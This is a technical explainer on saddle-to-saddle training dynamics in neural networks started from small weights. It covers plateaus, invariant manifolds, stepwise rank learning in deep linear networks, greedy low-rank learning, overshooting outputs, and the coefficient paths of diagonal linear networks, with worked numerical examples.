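# Saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the intermediate solutions that small-initialization networks visit

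## Plateaus, saddles and small starting weights

In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a neural network's error stays almost constant for a long time, drops quickly, then levels off again, repeating this pattern until training ends. On each flat stretch the network computes a simpler function than the one it ends with. The pattern is clearest when training starts from very small weights. Jacot, Ged and colleagues used the name in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) for a conjecture about networks without nonlinear units, but similar patterns appear in many other architectures.

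A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. The loss L measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets in the training data, often as an average squared difference. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly changing all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it fastest. Theorists mostly study gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, in which the weights θ change continuously according to dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ.

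A critical point, or fixed point, is a point where the gradient is zero, so gradient flow that starts there never moves. A saddle is a critical point from which the loss decreases in some direction, though strict usage also requires that it increase in another. The gradient is small near a saddle, so the weights move slowly and the loss hardly changes. This stretch of training is a plateau. The visited solution is the function the network computes during the plateau, and the escape is the departure from the saddle. The initialization scale α is the typical size of the starting weights, and "small initialization" means α close to zero.

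### The smallest example

Two weights are enough to produce a plateau. Let a network multiply its input by u and then by v, and let the target be the input itself, so that the loss for an input of 1 is ½(1 − uv)². Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this system for a target of any strength. Gradient flow gives

du/dt = v(1 − uv), dv/dt = u(1 − uv).

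Both rates are zero at u = v = 0, so the origin is a critical point. Near it the loss is roughly ½ − uv, which falls along u = v and rises along u = −v, so the origin is a saddle. Leaving it takes a long time because each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, and both are tiny.

Now start at u = v = ε, so that ε is the initialization scale. The difference u² − v² never changes under gradient flow, so the two weights stay equal, and their product a = uv obeys

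da/dt = 2a(1 − a).

This is the logistic equation, whose solution is an S-shaped curve. The product a starts at ε² and reaches one half after about ln(1/ε) time units, which is 6.9 for ε = 0.001. For the first 4.6 units, a stays below 0.01 and the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. By time 9.2, a has passed 0.99. Making the starting weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by 2.3 units but does not change how quickly the loss then drops, since the climb from a = 0.1 to a = 0.9 still takes 2.2 units.

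The delay grows logarithmically in 1/ε only when there are two small factors. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that in deeper networks the origin is a flatter saddle, where second derivatives alone may not reveal a downhill direction, and the delay can grow as a power of 1/ε. With three equal weights and the loss ½(1 − uvw)², the delay is about 1/ε. For ε = 0.001, that is about 1,000 time units, compared with 7 for the two-weight network.

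### Why saddles look like smaller networks

In this example, the two-weight network outputs zero at the origin, u = v = 0, just as a network with no hidden units does. The saddle at the origin therefore corresponds to a smaller network contained in the larger one, and the same holds much more generally.

A layer of H units computes f(x) = Σᵢ vᵢφ(x; uᵢ), where uᵢ and vᵢ are the input and output weights of unit i, and φ is the response of a single unit. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses a version of this formula that covers several architectures. A unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that the network slides across an image) or an attention head (the part of a transformer language model that lets one position in a text draw on others).

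Their first result is that a network with H − 1 units at a critical point remains at one after gaining a unit with zero input weights, u_H = 0, and zero output weights, v_H = 0. This assumes that a unit with zero input weights gives no response, φ(x; 0) = 0. The wider network computes the same function as the narrow one, so the gradients for the old units are still zero. The gradient for v_H is zero because it contains the factor φ(x; 0), and the gradient for u_H is zero because it contains the factor v_H.

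Adding a dead unit is one of several constructions. Another, which works for any φ, copies the input weights of unit i into the new unit and splits the old output weight between the two, with γvᵢ for one and (1 − γ)vᵢ for the other. If the response scales with the input weights, so that φ(x; cu) = cφ(x; u), the copied weights may also be rescaled. This condition holds for linear units and, when c ≥ 0, for ReLU units, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero.

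The first such constructions, the dead unit and the split copy, come from Fukumizu and Amari's *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (1999, published in 2000). They also asked when the embedded point is a saddle. A dead unit always gives one in their setting. A split copy gives a line of critical points as γ varies, and under a condition on second derivatives, part of that line consists of local minima. In their explanation of plateaus, training on one example at a time makes the weights wander randomly along these minima until they reach the part of the line made of saddles, where they can leave. Small initialization produces plateaus differently. Zhang and colleagues report that the saddles visited in their runs have dead units, rescaled copies or, in linear networks, units that are linear combinations of one another, so the plain split copy alone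 does not describe them.

The second result of Zhang and colleagues concerns movement. Write θᵢ = (vᵢ, uᵢ) for all the weights of unit i. Under gradient flow, each of these relations persists once it holds exactly:

- θᵢ = θⱼ, two units with equal weights, for any φ;
- θᵢ = 0, a unit with zero weights, if φ(x; 0) = 0;
- θᵢ = γθⱼ, two units with proportional weights, if φ scales with its weights as above (γ ≥ 0 for ReLU);
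- θᵢ = Σⱼ γⱼθⱼ, a unit that is a linear combination of others, if φ is linear in its weights.

In the simplest case, equal units receive equal gradients, so they stay equal. Each relation defines an invariant manifold, a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once it is exactly on it. Each independent relation makes one unit redundant. The effective width is the number of units that the current function needs. On an invariant manifold, it cannot exceed the width that the manifold allows, however many units the network has.

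A random start almost never lies exactly on such a set. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, point out that the starting points with identical neurons have measure zero, and that neurons that start different cannot become identical in finite time. The theorem alone therefore doesn't prevent an ordinary network from using all its units from the first step. The effect on training depends on how close the weights come to an invariant manifold and how long they stay near it.

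### From one saddle to the next

A toy loss from *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) shows a full cycle with two numbers:

L = (w₁² − 4)² + (w₂² − 1)².

Near the origin, w₁ grows at rate 16 and w₂ at rate 4. If both start at 0.001, then by time 0.48, w₁² is halfway to its final value of 4, while w₂ is still only about 0.007. The weights are close to the line w₂ = 0, which is an invariant manifold, and they follow it towards the saddle at (2, 0). The loss there is 1, down from 17 at the origin, and only a change in w₂ can lower it further. The loss stays on this second plateau while w₂ grows. At about time 1.73, w₂² reaches one half as the weights approach a minimum at (2, 1). Both waiting times grow in proportion to ln(1/α) as the starting value α shrinks.

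A network goes through the same cycle. Near a saddle of effective width h, some combination of the small leftover weights outgrows the rest. The weights then move away from the saddle, staying close to an invariant manifold of effective width h + 1, or slightly more if several combinations grow equally fast. The loss drops fast along that manifold until the weights approach a critical point of the wider effective network. If that network still cannot fit the data, the point is normally another saddle, and the next plateau begins.

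All of this depends on one combination getting well ahead of the others, and Zhang and colleagues find two ways this happens. When φ is linear in its weights, growth is exponential, at rates set by the data, as in the toy loss. When φ is quadratic, as in a simplified form of attention, the starting sizes of individual units determine which one gets ahead. In the simplest model of this case, dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.002 grows to infinity by time 500, while a unit that starts at 0.001 has only reached 0.002.

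The two results about critical points and invariant manifolds are theorems, and they hold for deep networks too. The claim that training passes from one saddle to the next rests on approximate arguments for two-layer networks and on simulations. In those simulations, six two-layer architectures, including ReLU, convolutional and attention networks, each paused at a one-unit solution before settling on a two-unit one. In a survey of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues list only one case with a proof for the whole trajectory from small starting weights, the diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own chain of weights. For fully connected linear networks, the path to the first saddle is well understood, but later steps are proved only under special assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights.

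Some evidence also comes from real data. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, starting from weights of about one millionth. The loss fell in two abrupt drops. The largest singular value of the first-layer weight matrix (a measure of its strength along one direction) grew at the first drop and the second largest grew at the second, while the third stayed near zero. The matrix was therefore approximately rank one after the first drop and rank two after the second, like that of a layer with one neuron and then two.

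Small starting weights are not enough to produce saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A tanh network behaves almost linearly at first, and its units line up along a single direction as they would in a linear network. But scaling a tanh unit's input weights does not scale its output by the same factor, so units with proportional weights do not form an invariant manifold, and nothing guides the network to a one-unit saddle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not show saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. An early plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss is therefore weak evidence that a network goes through the full sequence of saddles.

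### Large starting weights

In the two-weight example, there is no plateau if training starts at u = 2, v = 0 instead of near the saddle at the origin. The network computes the same function at both points, with zero output and a loss of ½, but at u = 2 the weight v immediately starts to grow at rate 2. The error 1 − uv then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−4t), so it halves within 0.18 time units.

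Jacot and colleagues made the contrast precise for deep linear networks with hidden layers of width w, drawing the starting weights at random with variance w^(−γ). As w grows, a start with γ < 1 lies very close to a global minimum and far from every saddle, while a start with γ > 1 lies close to a saddle and far from any global minimum. The two cases are separated by a variance of 1/w, which for a width of 1,000 means weights of about 0.03. Weights this small can still count as large because many of them together can have a large effect. When γ < 1, a tiny change in each weight is enough to fit the data, the relation between weight changes and output changes stays nearly constant, and for the usual losses the error falls exponentially. In their four-layer simulations, the wide networks showed this smooth decline for γ < 1, while for γ > 1 the plateaus became longer as the width grew.

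The dynamics change gradually as the scale of the starting weights increases. According to Zhang and colleagues, at intermediate scales the plateaus are shorter and the weights pass farther from the saddles, but the network still learns roughly from simple to complex. Large starting weights can also lead to plateaus if they have low rank, because they then lie near an invariant manifold.

### What happens after the escape

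A network can leave a saddle without losing what it learned there. In the toy loss, w₁ stays at 2 while w₂ grows, so the final solution keeps everything in the intermediate one. Gradient flow also never raises the training loss, so anything that gets worse after an escape must show up on another measure, such as performance on new data or on a different task.

As a working definition, a transient capability is a score on a named test that rises during training and later falls clearly while training continues. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a model that learned to complete analogies, then gradually assigned less probability to the correct answer as training continued. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes models that first generalize to new tasks from examples in their input and later fall back on memorized tasks, while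 minimizing the same training objective throughout. Neither example shows by itself that the lost ability belonged to a saddle. The question in every case is whether the network keeps the visited solution's abilities and adds to them after the escape, or whether the next solution replaces them.

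## Deep linear networks learn one rank at a time

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. The product of those matrices is a matrix, so the network can't compute anything a single layer couldn't, but depth changes how it learns. When all the matrices start small, training passes through a sequence of simpler maps, each of higher rank than the last. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, which for a linear network is the effective width.

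### An exact solution for two layers

Saxe and colleagues arrived at the two-weight system described earlier by simplifying a full two-layer network, ŷ = W₂W₁x. Two averages over the training data drive its learning. One is Σₓ, the average of xxᵀ, which records how the inputs vary together. The other is Σ, the average of yxᵀ, which records how the targets vary with the inputs. Gradient flow on half the average squared error gives

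dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁Σₓ), dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁Σₓ)W₁ᵀ.

These equations are hard to solve in general because every weight affects every other. Two assumptions separate the equations. First, the inputs are whitened, so their features are uncorrelated with equal variance and Σₓ is the identity matrix. Σ is then the linear map that best fits the data, and its singular value decomposition splits it into modes. Each mode has a strength s, an input direction and an output direction, and the directions of different modes are perpendicular.

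Second, the weights are aligned with the modes. Each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, perpendicular to those of the other modes. W₁ carries the mode's input direction to that hidden direction with weight p, and W₂ carries it on to the output direction with weight q. The modes then have no effect on each other, and each one obeys

dp/dt = q(s − pq), dq/dt = p(s − pq).

As in the two-weight example, equal starting weights stay equal, and the mode's current strength a = pq rises in an S-shape:

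da/dt = 2a(s − a), with solution a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀).

Here a₀ is the mode's starting strength. The mode reaches half its final strength s at time ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), so a mode with three times the final strength takes roughly a third as long to get halfway.

If a target has two modes, of strengths 3 and 1, and the network starts both at a₀ = 10⁻⁶, the strong mode is half grown at time 2.5 and the weak one at time 6.9. At time 4, the strong mode has reached 2.9997 and the weak one only 0.003, so the network is almost exactly the best rank-one fit to the target. This is because keeping the strongest modes of a matrix and dropping the rest gives its best approximation of that rank. The loss, ½(3 − a₁)² + ½(1 − a₂)², starts at 5, drops to about 0.5 as the strong mode grows, stays there until the weak mode grows, and then falls to zero.

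With a₀ = 10⁻¹², the arrival times become 4.8 and 13.8. The gap between them grows from 4.4 to 9.0, so the rank-one plateau lasts about twice as long. For small a₀, the gap is about ½ ln(1/a₀)(1/s₂ − 1/s₁), where s₁ is the larger strength.

The weak mode grows exponentially from the start, alongside the strong one, and the plateau is the delay between their arrivals. If the strengths are 3 and 2.9 and a₀ = 10⁻⁶, the modes arrive only 0.08 apart, while the strong mode takes 0.7 to climb from a tenth to nine tenths of its final value. The loss then drops only once, and the network goes from rank zero to rank two with no visible plateau at rank one.

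A wide enough network has many more saddles than it visits. Any map with some subset of the modes at full strength and the others at zero corresponds to a critical point. With five modes, there are 32 such maps. A network that starts with all modes at the same small strength comes near only six of them, those that contain the strongest k modes for k from 0 to 5.

A single-layer network learns all its modes together instead of one at a time. Each mode's strength b follows db/dt = s − b, so all modes approach their final strengths s at the same relative rate, and the loss decays smoothly.

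### How much the assumptions matter

Small random weights become approximately aligned during training. While the weights are tiny, the product W₂W₁ is negligible and the equations for a mode reduce to dp/dt = sq and dq/dt = sp. The sum p + q then grows as e^(st) and the difference p − q shrinks as e^(−st), so the two weights converge. Competition between modes also pushes their hidden directions apart. Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on a linear network that started from small random weights and learned 1,000 output features for 32 inputs. The simulated curves matched it reasonably well, with some delay from the early competition. A tanh network trained on the same data behaved similarly, although they expected this to depend on the task.

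Whitening is a stronger restriction, since real inputs are usually correlated. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, replaced whitening with the condition that Σₓ and Σ share their input directions, at least approximately. Each mode then has a strength σ in Σ and an input variance λ along its direction. Its final strength is σ/λ, but its arrival time depends on σ, so the order of learning can differ from the order of final strengths. In a linear autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input, σ equals λ for every mode. All modes end at strength 1, but the network learns the directions with the most variance first.

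Gidel and colleagues measured how far real datasets depart from the condition, on a scale where 0 means that it holds exactly. They found 0.028 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.030 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 0.17 for a reduced-size version of ImageNet. The departure from whitening was about 0.7 for all three. But the bound on the resulting error grows as e^(ct²) with training time t, and the plateaus lengthen as the starting weights shrink. Their theorem about the limit of vanishing starting weights therefore requires the departure from the condition to shrink even faster than the weights do, so it doesn't cover a fixed departure such as 0.03.

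Where the theorem applies, the plateaus become exact. Each weight starts at size α, so a₀ = α². With time measured in units of ln(1/α), a mode of strength σ switches on abruptly at time 1/σ. Between the kth and (k + 1)th switches, the network converges to the best rank-k fit. For strengths 3 and 1, the rank-one solution lasts from time ⅓ to time 1.

Gidel and colleagues also proved stepwise learning for ordinary gradient descent, which moves in finite steps. This does not follow from the gradient flow result, because the usual argument that the two stay close covers only a fixed stretch of time, and here the training time goes to infinity as α shrinks. The proof's conditions limit the step size by the largest strength and the gaps between strengths, however long training lasts. For whitened inputs and strengths 3 and 1, any step below 1/6 is small enough. For strengths 3 and 2.9, the limit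 is about 0.006, because larger steps might not keep such similar modes apart.

### What more layers change

With N weight matrices, a mode is a product of N weights. If they all start equal, its strength obeys

da/dt = N·a^(2 − 2/N)·(s − a).

For N = 2 this is the earlier equation. For N = 3 the factor a^(4/3) makes early growth much slower than exponential, since a tiny a now has an even tinier rate. Here are the results for the target with strengths 3 and 1:

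| Layers | Starting strength a₀ | Strong mode half grown at | Weak mode half grown at | Weak mode's strength when the strong one is half grown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 10⁻¹² | 4.8 | 13.8 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 33 | 99 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last column shows how closely the network approaches the rank-one saddle. By the time the strong mode is half grown, the weak mode has grown 144-fold in the two-layer network but only about threefold in the three-layer network, from the same starting strength of 10⁻⁶. Greater depth lengthens the plateaus and also brings the visited solutions closer to exact low rank.

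Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, showed how small the starting weights must be for learning to be incremental, meaning that the stronger mode nearly reaches its target before the weaker one has grown much. When the ratio r of the two strengths is close to 1, two-layer models need a starting strength that is exponentially small in 1/(r − 1), while for models with three or more layers, a power of r − 1 is enough.

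A two-layer network needs much smaller starting weights than a three-layer network to learn modes of similar strength one at a time. Suppose the strengths are 1.1 and 1, and the stronger mode must reach 90 percent of its target before the weaker one reaches 10 percent. By the growth equation, the starting weights must be about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ in a two-layer network but only 0.045 in a three-layer network. Clean steps between such modes are therefore unlikely in an ordinary two-layer linear network but plausible in a deeper one. Gissin and colleagues proved the two-layer result for both gradient flow and gradient descent with finite steps, but the deeper result only for gradient flow.

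### What holds for random starting weights

The formulas so far assume aligned or nearly aligned weights. Jacot and colleagues dropped both this assumption and the whitening assumption. They gave the network random Gaussian weights, multiplied them all by α, and let α go to zero with the width fixed. The loss can be any smooth convex function of the network's overall matrix, provided the zero matrix is not a minimum.

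Their theorem covers the first step, from the origin to the next saddle. It assumes that the gradient of the loss with respect to the overall matrix, at zero, has a single largest singular value. Then, as α shrinks, the path out of the origin converges to that of a network with one unit per hidden layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. This path leads to a critical point of rank one. This happens because the fastest path out of the origin uses only the leading pair of singular vectors. The time needed to leave the origin grows as ln(1/α) for two layers and as α^(−(L−2)) for L > 2 layers.

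For networks with up to three layers, the theorem holds with probability 1 over the random initialization. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues proved only that it holds with probability at least one half, because they could not rule out that the weights get stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it. They expect the true probability to be 1.

The rest of the path is a conjecture. After the rank-one saddle, they expect the network to follow the path of a width-two network to the next critical point, then that of a width-three network, until it fits the data. They named two obstacles to a proof:

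- The network may approach the rank-one saddle from an unlucky direction, with too little weight along the fastest way out. At the origin, the random start makes this unlikely, but by the second saddle the earlier dynamics have shaped the remaining weights.
- In networks with more than two layers, the second saddle has a different shape from the first. The loss curves upwards in some directions and is extremely flat in others, so the argument used at the origin does not carry over.

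Adding a little random noise to the weights near each saddle would remove the first obstacle. The paper's simulations are consistent with the conjecture. A four-layer network of width 100, trained to fill in a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three, showed three plateaus, one for the origin and one for each of two later saddles.

Their comparison of starting variances w^(−γ), where w is the width, also shows that for γ > 1 the distance from the starting point to the nearest saddle shrinks as w^(−(γ−1)/2). For γ = 2, a network 100 times wider therefore starts 10 times closer. At the boundary, γ = 1, the nearest saddle and the nearest global minimum are at comparable distances. Networks trained at γ = 1 still showed plateaus, but these did not get longer when the width increased from 100 to 1,000.

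The two regimes also reach different solutions. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to recover a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20 percent of its entries. Networks with large starting weights found solutions of nearly full rank that predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero, while the test error approached zero for networks with small starting weights. The theorem about the first escape applies to vanishing starting weights at a fixed width, so extending it to every γ > 1 is another conjecture.

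### A greedy algorithm for the whole path

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, described the full sequence as an algorithm, which they called greedy low-rank learning. They studied a symmetric version of the two-layer network, W = UUᵀ, with a convex loss f(W). The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with W = 0.
2. Find the direction in which adding a small rank-one piece lowers the loss fastest. This is the top eigenvector of −∇f(W).
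3. Add a tiny column in that direction to U, and train all the columns until they stop moving.
4. If W now minimizes the loss, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

They proved that gradient flow from vanishing starting weights follows the first round of this algorithm if the top eigenvalue at zero is positive and unique. For later rounds, they had to assume that the network approaches each saddle with enough leftover weight in the top escape direction. Jacot and colleagues found the same gap. In experiments on a 20 × 20 rank-three matrix with 30 percent of its entries observed, gradient descent's path approached the algorithm's as the starting weights shrank, in each of 20 random runs per scale. For networks of three or more layers, they proved the first round only for starting weights proportional to the identity matrix.

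Because all the columns keep training in step 3, learning a second component can change the first. This doesn't happen in the aligned example, where the strong mode stays at 3 while the weak one grows. It also didn't happen in a five-layer simulation in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), where the singular values and vectors stayed the same once the network had learned them. But when the data include only some entries of a matrix, the modes are no longer independent, and the best rank-one fit need not be a component of the best rank-two fit. The later solution may then change the earlier one as well as add to it.

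The greedy description also contradicts an earlier conjecture that gradient flow from vanishing weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Li and colleagues built a 4 × 4 counterexample with six observed entries. A rank-two matrix with nuclear norm 400 fits these entries, and so does a rank-one matrix with nuclear norm 20,002. Gradient flow converges to the rank-one matrix because the first round already fits the data, so no second round begins.

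### Proofs beyond the first saddle

*Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) analyzes the same symmetric factorization when the whole target matrix is observed. Its closed-form solution shows that the network learns the singular values one by one, from largest to smallest, if they are distinct. The paper gives explicit estimates for small but finite starting weights, including weights that are not aligned with the target. For this loss, the analysis therefore covers every saddle on the path, not just the first.

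That still leaves out partly observed matrices and deeper networks. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* covers a much wider class of networks, including deep linear ones, but follows them only to the first saddle after the origin. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of the full sequence for certain linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific training data. It describes the whole course of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

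### Outputs can overshoot

In the aligned solution, every mode only grows. Individual outputs can still rise and then fall, because each output is a sum over modes and some modes contribute negatively.

The smallest example is the target matrix ((2, 1), (1, 2)), written row by row, whose modes have strengths 3 and 1. When the network has learned these modes to strengths a₁ and a₂, the strong mode adds a₁/2 to all four entries, and the weak mode adds a₂/2 to the diagonal entries and subtracts it from the other two. At the rank-one saddle, a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 0, so all four entries equal 1.5. As the network then learns the weak mode, the diagonal entries rise to 2 and the off-diagonal entries fall to 1.

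With a₀ = 10⁻⁶, the off-diagonal entries first pass through their correct value of 1 at time 2.6. They overshoot to 1.5, stay close to it for most of the plateau, and are back within 0.01 of the correct value by time 9.2. The total loss falls throughout. During the overshoot, it falls because the squared error of the diagonal entries decreases by more than that of the off-diagonal entries increases. At time 2.6 the off-diagonal entries are correct but the diagonal ones are too low by 1, for a loss of 1. On the plateau all four are wrong by 0.5, for a loss of 0.5.

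Whether this looks like a lost ability depends on the test. For example, if the network must have off-diagonal entries above 1.25 to pass, it passes from about time 2.8 to 6.9 and fails afterwards because the second mode lowers those entries. It has still kept its whole first solution, since the strong mode remains at 3.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used this effect to model why children sometimes hold false beliefs that they cannot have learned from experience, such as that worms have bones. They trained a two-layer linear network on the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Its prediction that a salmon can fly rose at first and fell later in training. The first two modes, one shared by all four items and the other separating animals from plants, raised this prediction, and the third mode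 lowered it again.

A version with only two animals shows where the error comes from. Suppose both can move, only the canary can fly, and only the salmon can swim. The modes have strengths √3 and 1. The stronger mode is the same for both animals, so on the plateau the network predicts flying at ½ for each, the average of the two correct answers. Learning the weaker mode then moves the predictions to 1 for the canary and 0 for the salmon.

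In the growth equations, the network's prediction for any property of any item can rise and then fall in this way if different modes contribute to it with opposite signs. Saxe and colleagues proved that this never happens in a single-layer network, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards the correct value. The false belief can therefore arise without misleading data, because the deep network learns the modes at different times. The simulation reproduces the rise and fall, but it does not test whether children's beliefs arise in the same way.

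In classification, accuracy can drop before the loss changes much. A classifier predicts the class with the largest output, so its accuracy depends on the outputs' relative sizes, not their scale, and a network with tiny weights can still classify many inputs correctly. But once one mode outgrows the rest, the outputs for all inputs lie along a single line, and the network can predict at most two classes, those with the largest and smallest coefficients on that line. With ten equally common classes, its accuracy is then at most 20 percent. *The Accuracy Well* (2026), which builds on the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, proves that the first rank-one escape creates this kind of bottleneck and that the loss hardly changes on the way to it.

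## Diagonal linear networks switch inputs on and off

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) proved which saddles the diagonal linear network visits and when it makes each jump, all the way to the final solution. Training can remove a component that this network learned earlier, which never happens to the modes of an aligned linear network.

### The model and its saddles

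A two-layer diagonal linear network for linear regression predicts a number y from d inputs as a weighted sum, β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d. Each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and training adjusts these weights, whereas ordinary regression adjusts β directly. In vector form, β = u ⊙ v, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The loss L(β) is half the average squared error over n training examples.

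If gᵢ is the slope of L with respect to βᵢ, then the slope with respect to uᵢ is gᵢvᵢ, and the slope with respect to vᵢ is gᵢuᵢ. At a critical point both are zero, so either gᵢ = 0 or both weights of input i are zero. Inputs whose weights are both zero don't affect the output, and the coefficients of the remaining inputs give the best fit that uses only those inputs. The effective width is the number of inputs in that subset.

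Pesme and Flammarion prove that every critical point of the loss is either a global minimum or a saddle. Each subset of the inputs gives a candidate intermediate solution, and training can skip some of them, as it can with the modes of a linear network.

### From weights to coefficients

Training starts with every uᵢ at √2·α and every vᵢ at zero, so all coefficients start at zero. Gradient flow gives

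duᵢ/dt = −gᵢvᵢ, dvᵢ/dt = −gᵢuᵢ.

The difference uᵢ² − vᵢ² never changes, so it stays at 2α². By the product rule, βᵢ changes at rate −(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)gᵢ. The sum uᵢ² + vᵢ² follows from the fixed difference and the product, and it equals 2√(βᵢ² + α⁴). The weights therefore drop out of the equation:

dβᵢ/dt = −2√(βᵢ² + α⁴) · gᵢ.

A coefficient near zero hardly moves, however steep the loss is. Dividing by the factor 2√(βᵢ² + α⁴) and integrating from the start gives

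½ arcsinh(βᵢ/α²) = −∫ gᵢ dt,

where arcsinh is the inverse of the hyperbolic sine and grows like a logarithm. This is a mirror flow: the gradient adds up in a transformed version of β, and β follows from that total. The left side is itself the slope of a function of β called the hyperbolic entropy. For small α, this function is approximately ln(1/α) times the ℓ₁ norm ‖β‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

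The same formula shows why time needs rescaling. Because α² is so small, the accumulated gradient must reach about ln(1/α) before βᵢ has an ordinary size. If α shrinks while t stays fixed, the network never leaves the origin. Pesme and Flammarion therefore measure time in units of ln(1/α), so that τ = t/ln(1/α). Let sᵢ be the negative gradient −gᵢ accumulated over this rescaled time. When sᵢ is positive and not close to zero, the formula becomes

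βᵢ ≈ ½α^(2(1 − sᵢ)).

For α = 0.001, the coefficient is 0.0005 at sᵢ = 0.5, about 0.03 at 0.8, 0.5 at 1 and about 8 at 1.2. As α goes to zero, any value of sᵢ below 1 gives a coefficient of zero, and any value above 1 would give an infinite one, which the loss rules out. Negative values work the same way, so each sᵢ stays within [−1, 1] and limits its coefficient:

- if sᵢ is strictly between −1 and 1, then βᵢ = 0;
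- if sᵢ = 1, then βᵢ is zero or positive;
- if sᵢ = −1, then βᵢ is zero or negative.

### The path as an algorithm

These conditions determine the whole path in the limit of vanishing α. Pesme and Flammarion compute it as follows:

1. Start with τ = 0, β = 0 and s = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of L at β. If it is zero, stop.
3. While the network stays at β, each sᵢ moves at the constant rate −gᵢ. Find the first moment when a moving sᵢ reaches 1 or −1. This is the next jump time.
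4. Jump to the β with the lowest loss among those that the current values of s allow. Go back to step 2.

The loss falls at every jump, and the algorithm ends after at most 2^d steps. The data only need to be in general position, which excludes certain exact coincidences among the inputs. Data drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability 1.

If there are more inputs than examples, many different coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, and the path ends at the one with the smallest ℓ₁ norm. To see why, let X be the matrix of inputs, with one example per row. Every gradient of L is a linear combination of the rows of X, so s is too, and s·β depends only on the predictions Xβ. All perfect fits make the same predictions, so they have the same s·β. For the final β, this value equals ‖β‖₁, because sᵢ is the sign of βᵢ wherever βᵢ is nonzero. For any other perfect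 fit, it is at most that fit's ℓ₁ norm, because no sᵢ exceeds 1 in size. So no other perfect fit has a smaller norm.

The nuclear norm is the matrix version of the ℓ₁ norm, so diagonal networks follow the same kind of norm-minimization rule that Li and colleagues refuted for full matrices.

Pesme and Flammarion also prove that gradient flow converges to this path as α → 0, uniformly over any stretch of rescaled time that stays away from the jumps. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and in their experiments the agreement got worse after each saddle. Some of their plots use α = 10⁻¹²⁰, far smaller than any practical starting weight.

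### An input used, dropped and reversed

Their main example has two inputs. The gradient is ∇L = A(β − β*), with

A = ((1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.1)) and β* = (−0.2, 2).

The lower-right entry of A, 0.1, is the value that reproduces the saddles they report. The example also leaves out the factor 1/n in the loss. With two examples, restoring it would double all the times and halve all the losses. The algorithm gives this path:

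| Rescaled time τ | Coefficients β | Loss | Rate of change of s | s at the end of the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (0, 0) | 0.14 | (0.2, 0.16) | (1, 0.8) |
| 5 to 6.67 | (0.2, 0) | 0.12 | (0, 0.12) | (1, 1) |
| 6.67 to 23.3 | (0, 1.6) | 0.012 | (−0.12, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| from 23.3 | (−0.2, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

At the origin, the loss is steeper for the first input, so s₁ reaches 1 first. The network jumps to the best fit with that input alone, which has a coefficient of 0.2. This has the wrong sign, since the correct coefficient is −0.2. The first input is useful at this stage only because it is positively correlated with the second.

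At time 6.67, s₂ also reaches 1. Both inputs are now available, but the network can't yet jump to the minimum at (−0.2, 2). A negative first coefficient requires s₁ = −1, while s₁ is still 1 and can only change continuously. The network instead jumps to (0, 1.6), the best fit with nonnegative coefficients, so the first input switches off.

The network then stays at (0, 1.6) for 16.7 time units, more than twice as long as all the earlier stages together. During this time s₁ goes from 1 to −1, passing zero at time 15, when both weights of the first input are back at their starting values. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that the product u₁v₁ can change sign only by passing through the starting point, because u₁² − v₁² keeps its starting value. The network therefore spends half of this plateau undoing what it learned about the first input and half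 relearning it with the opposite sign.

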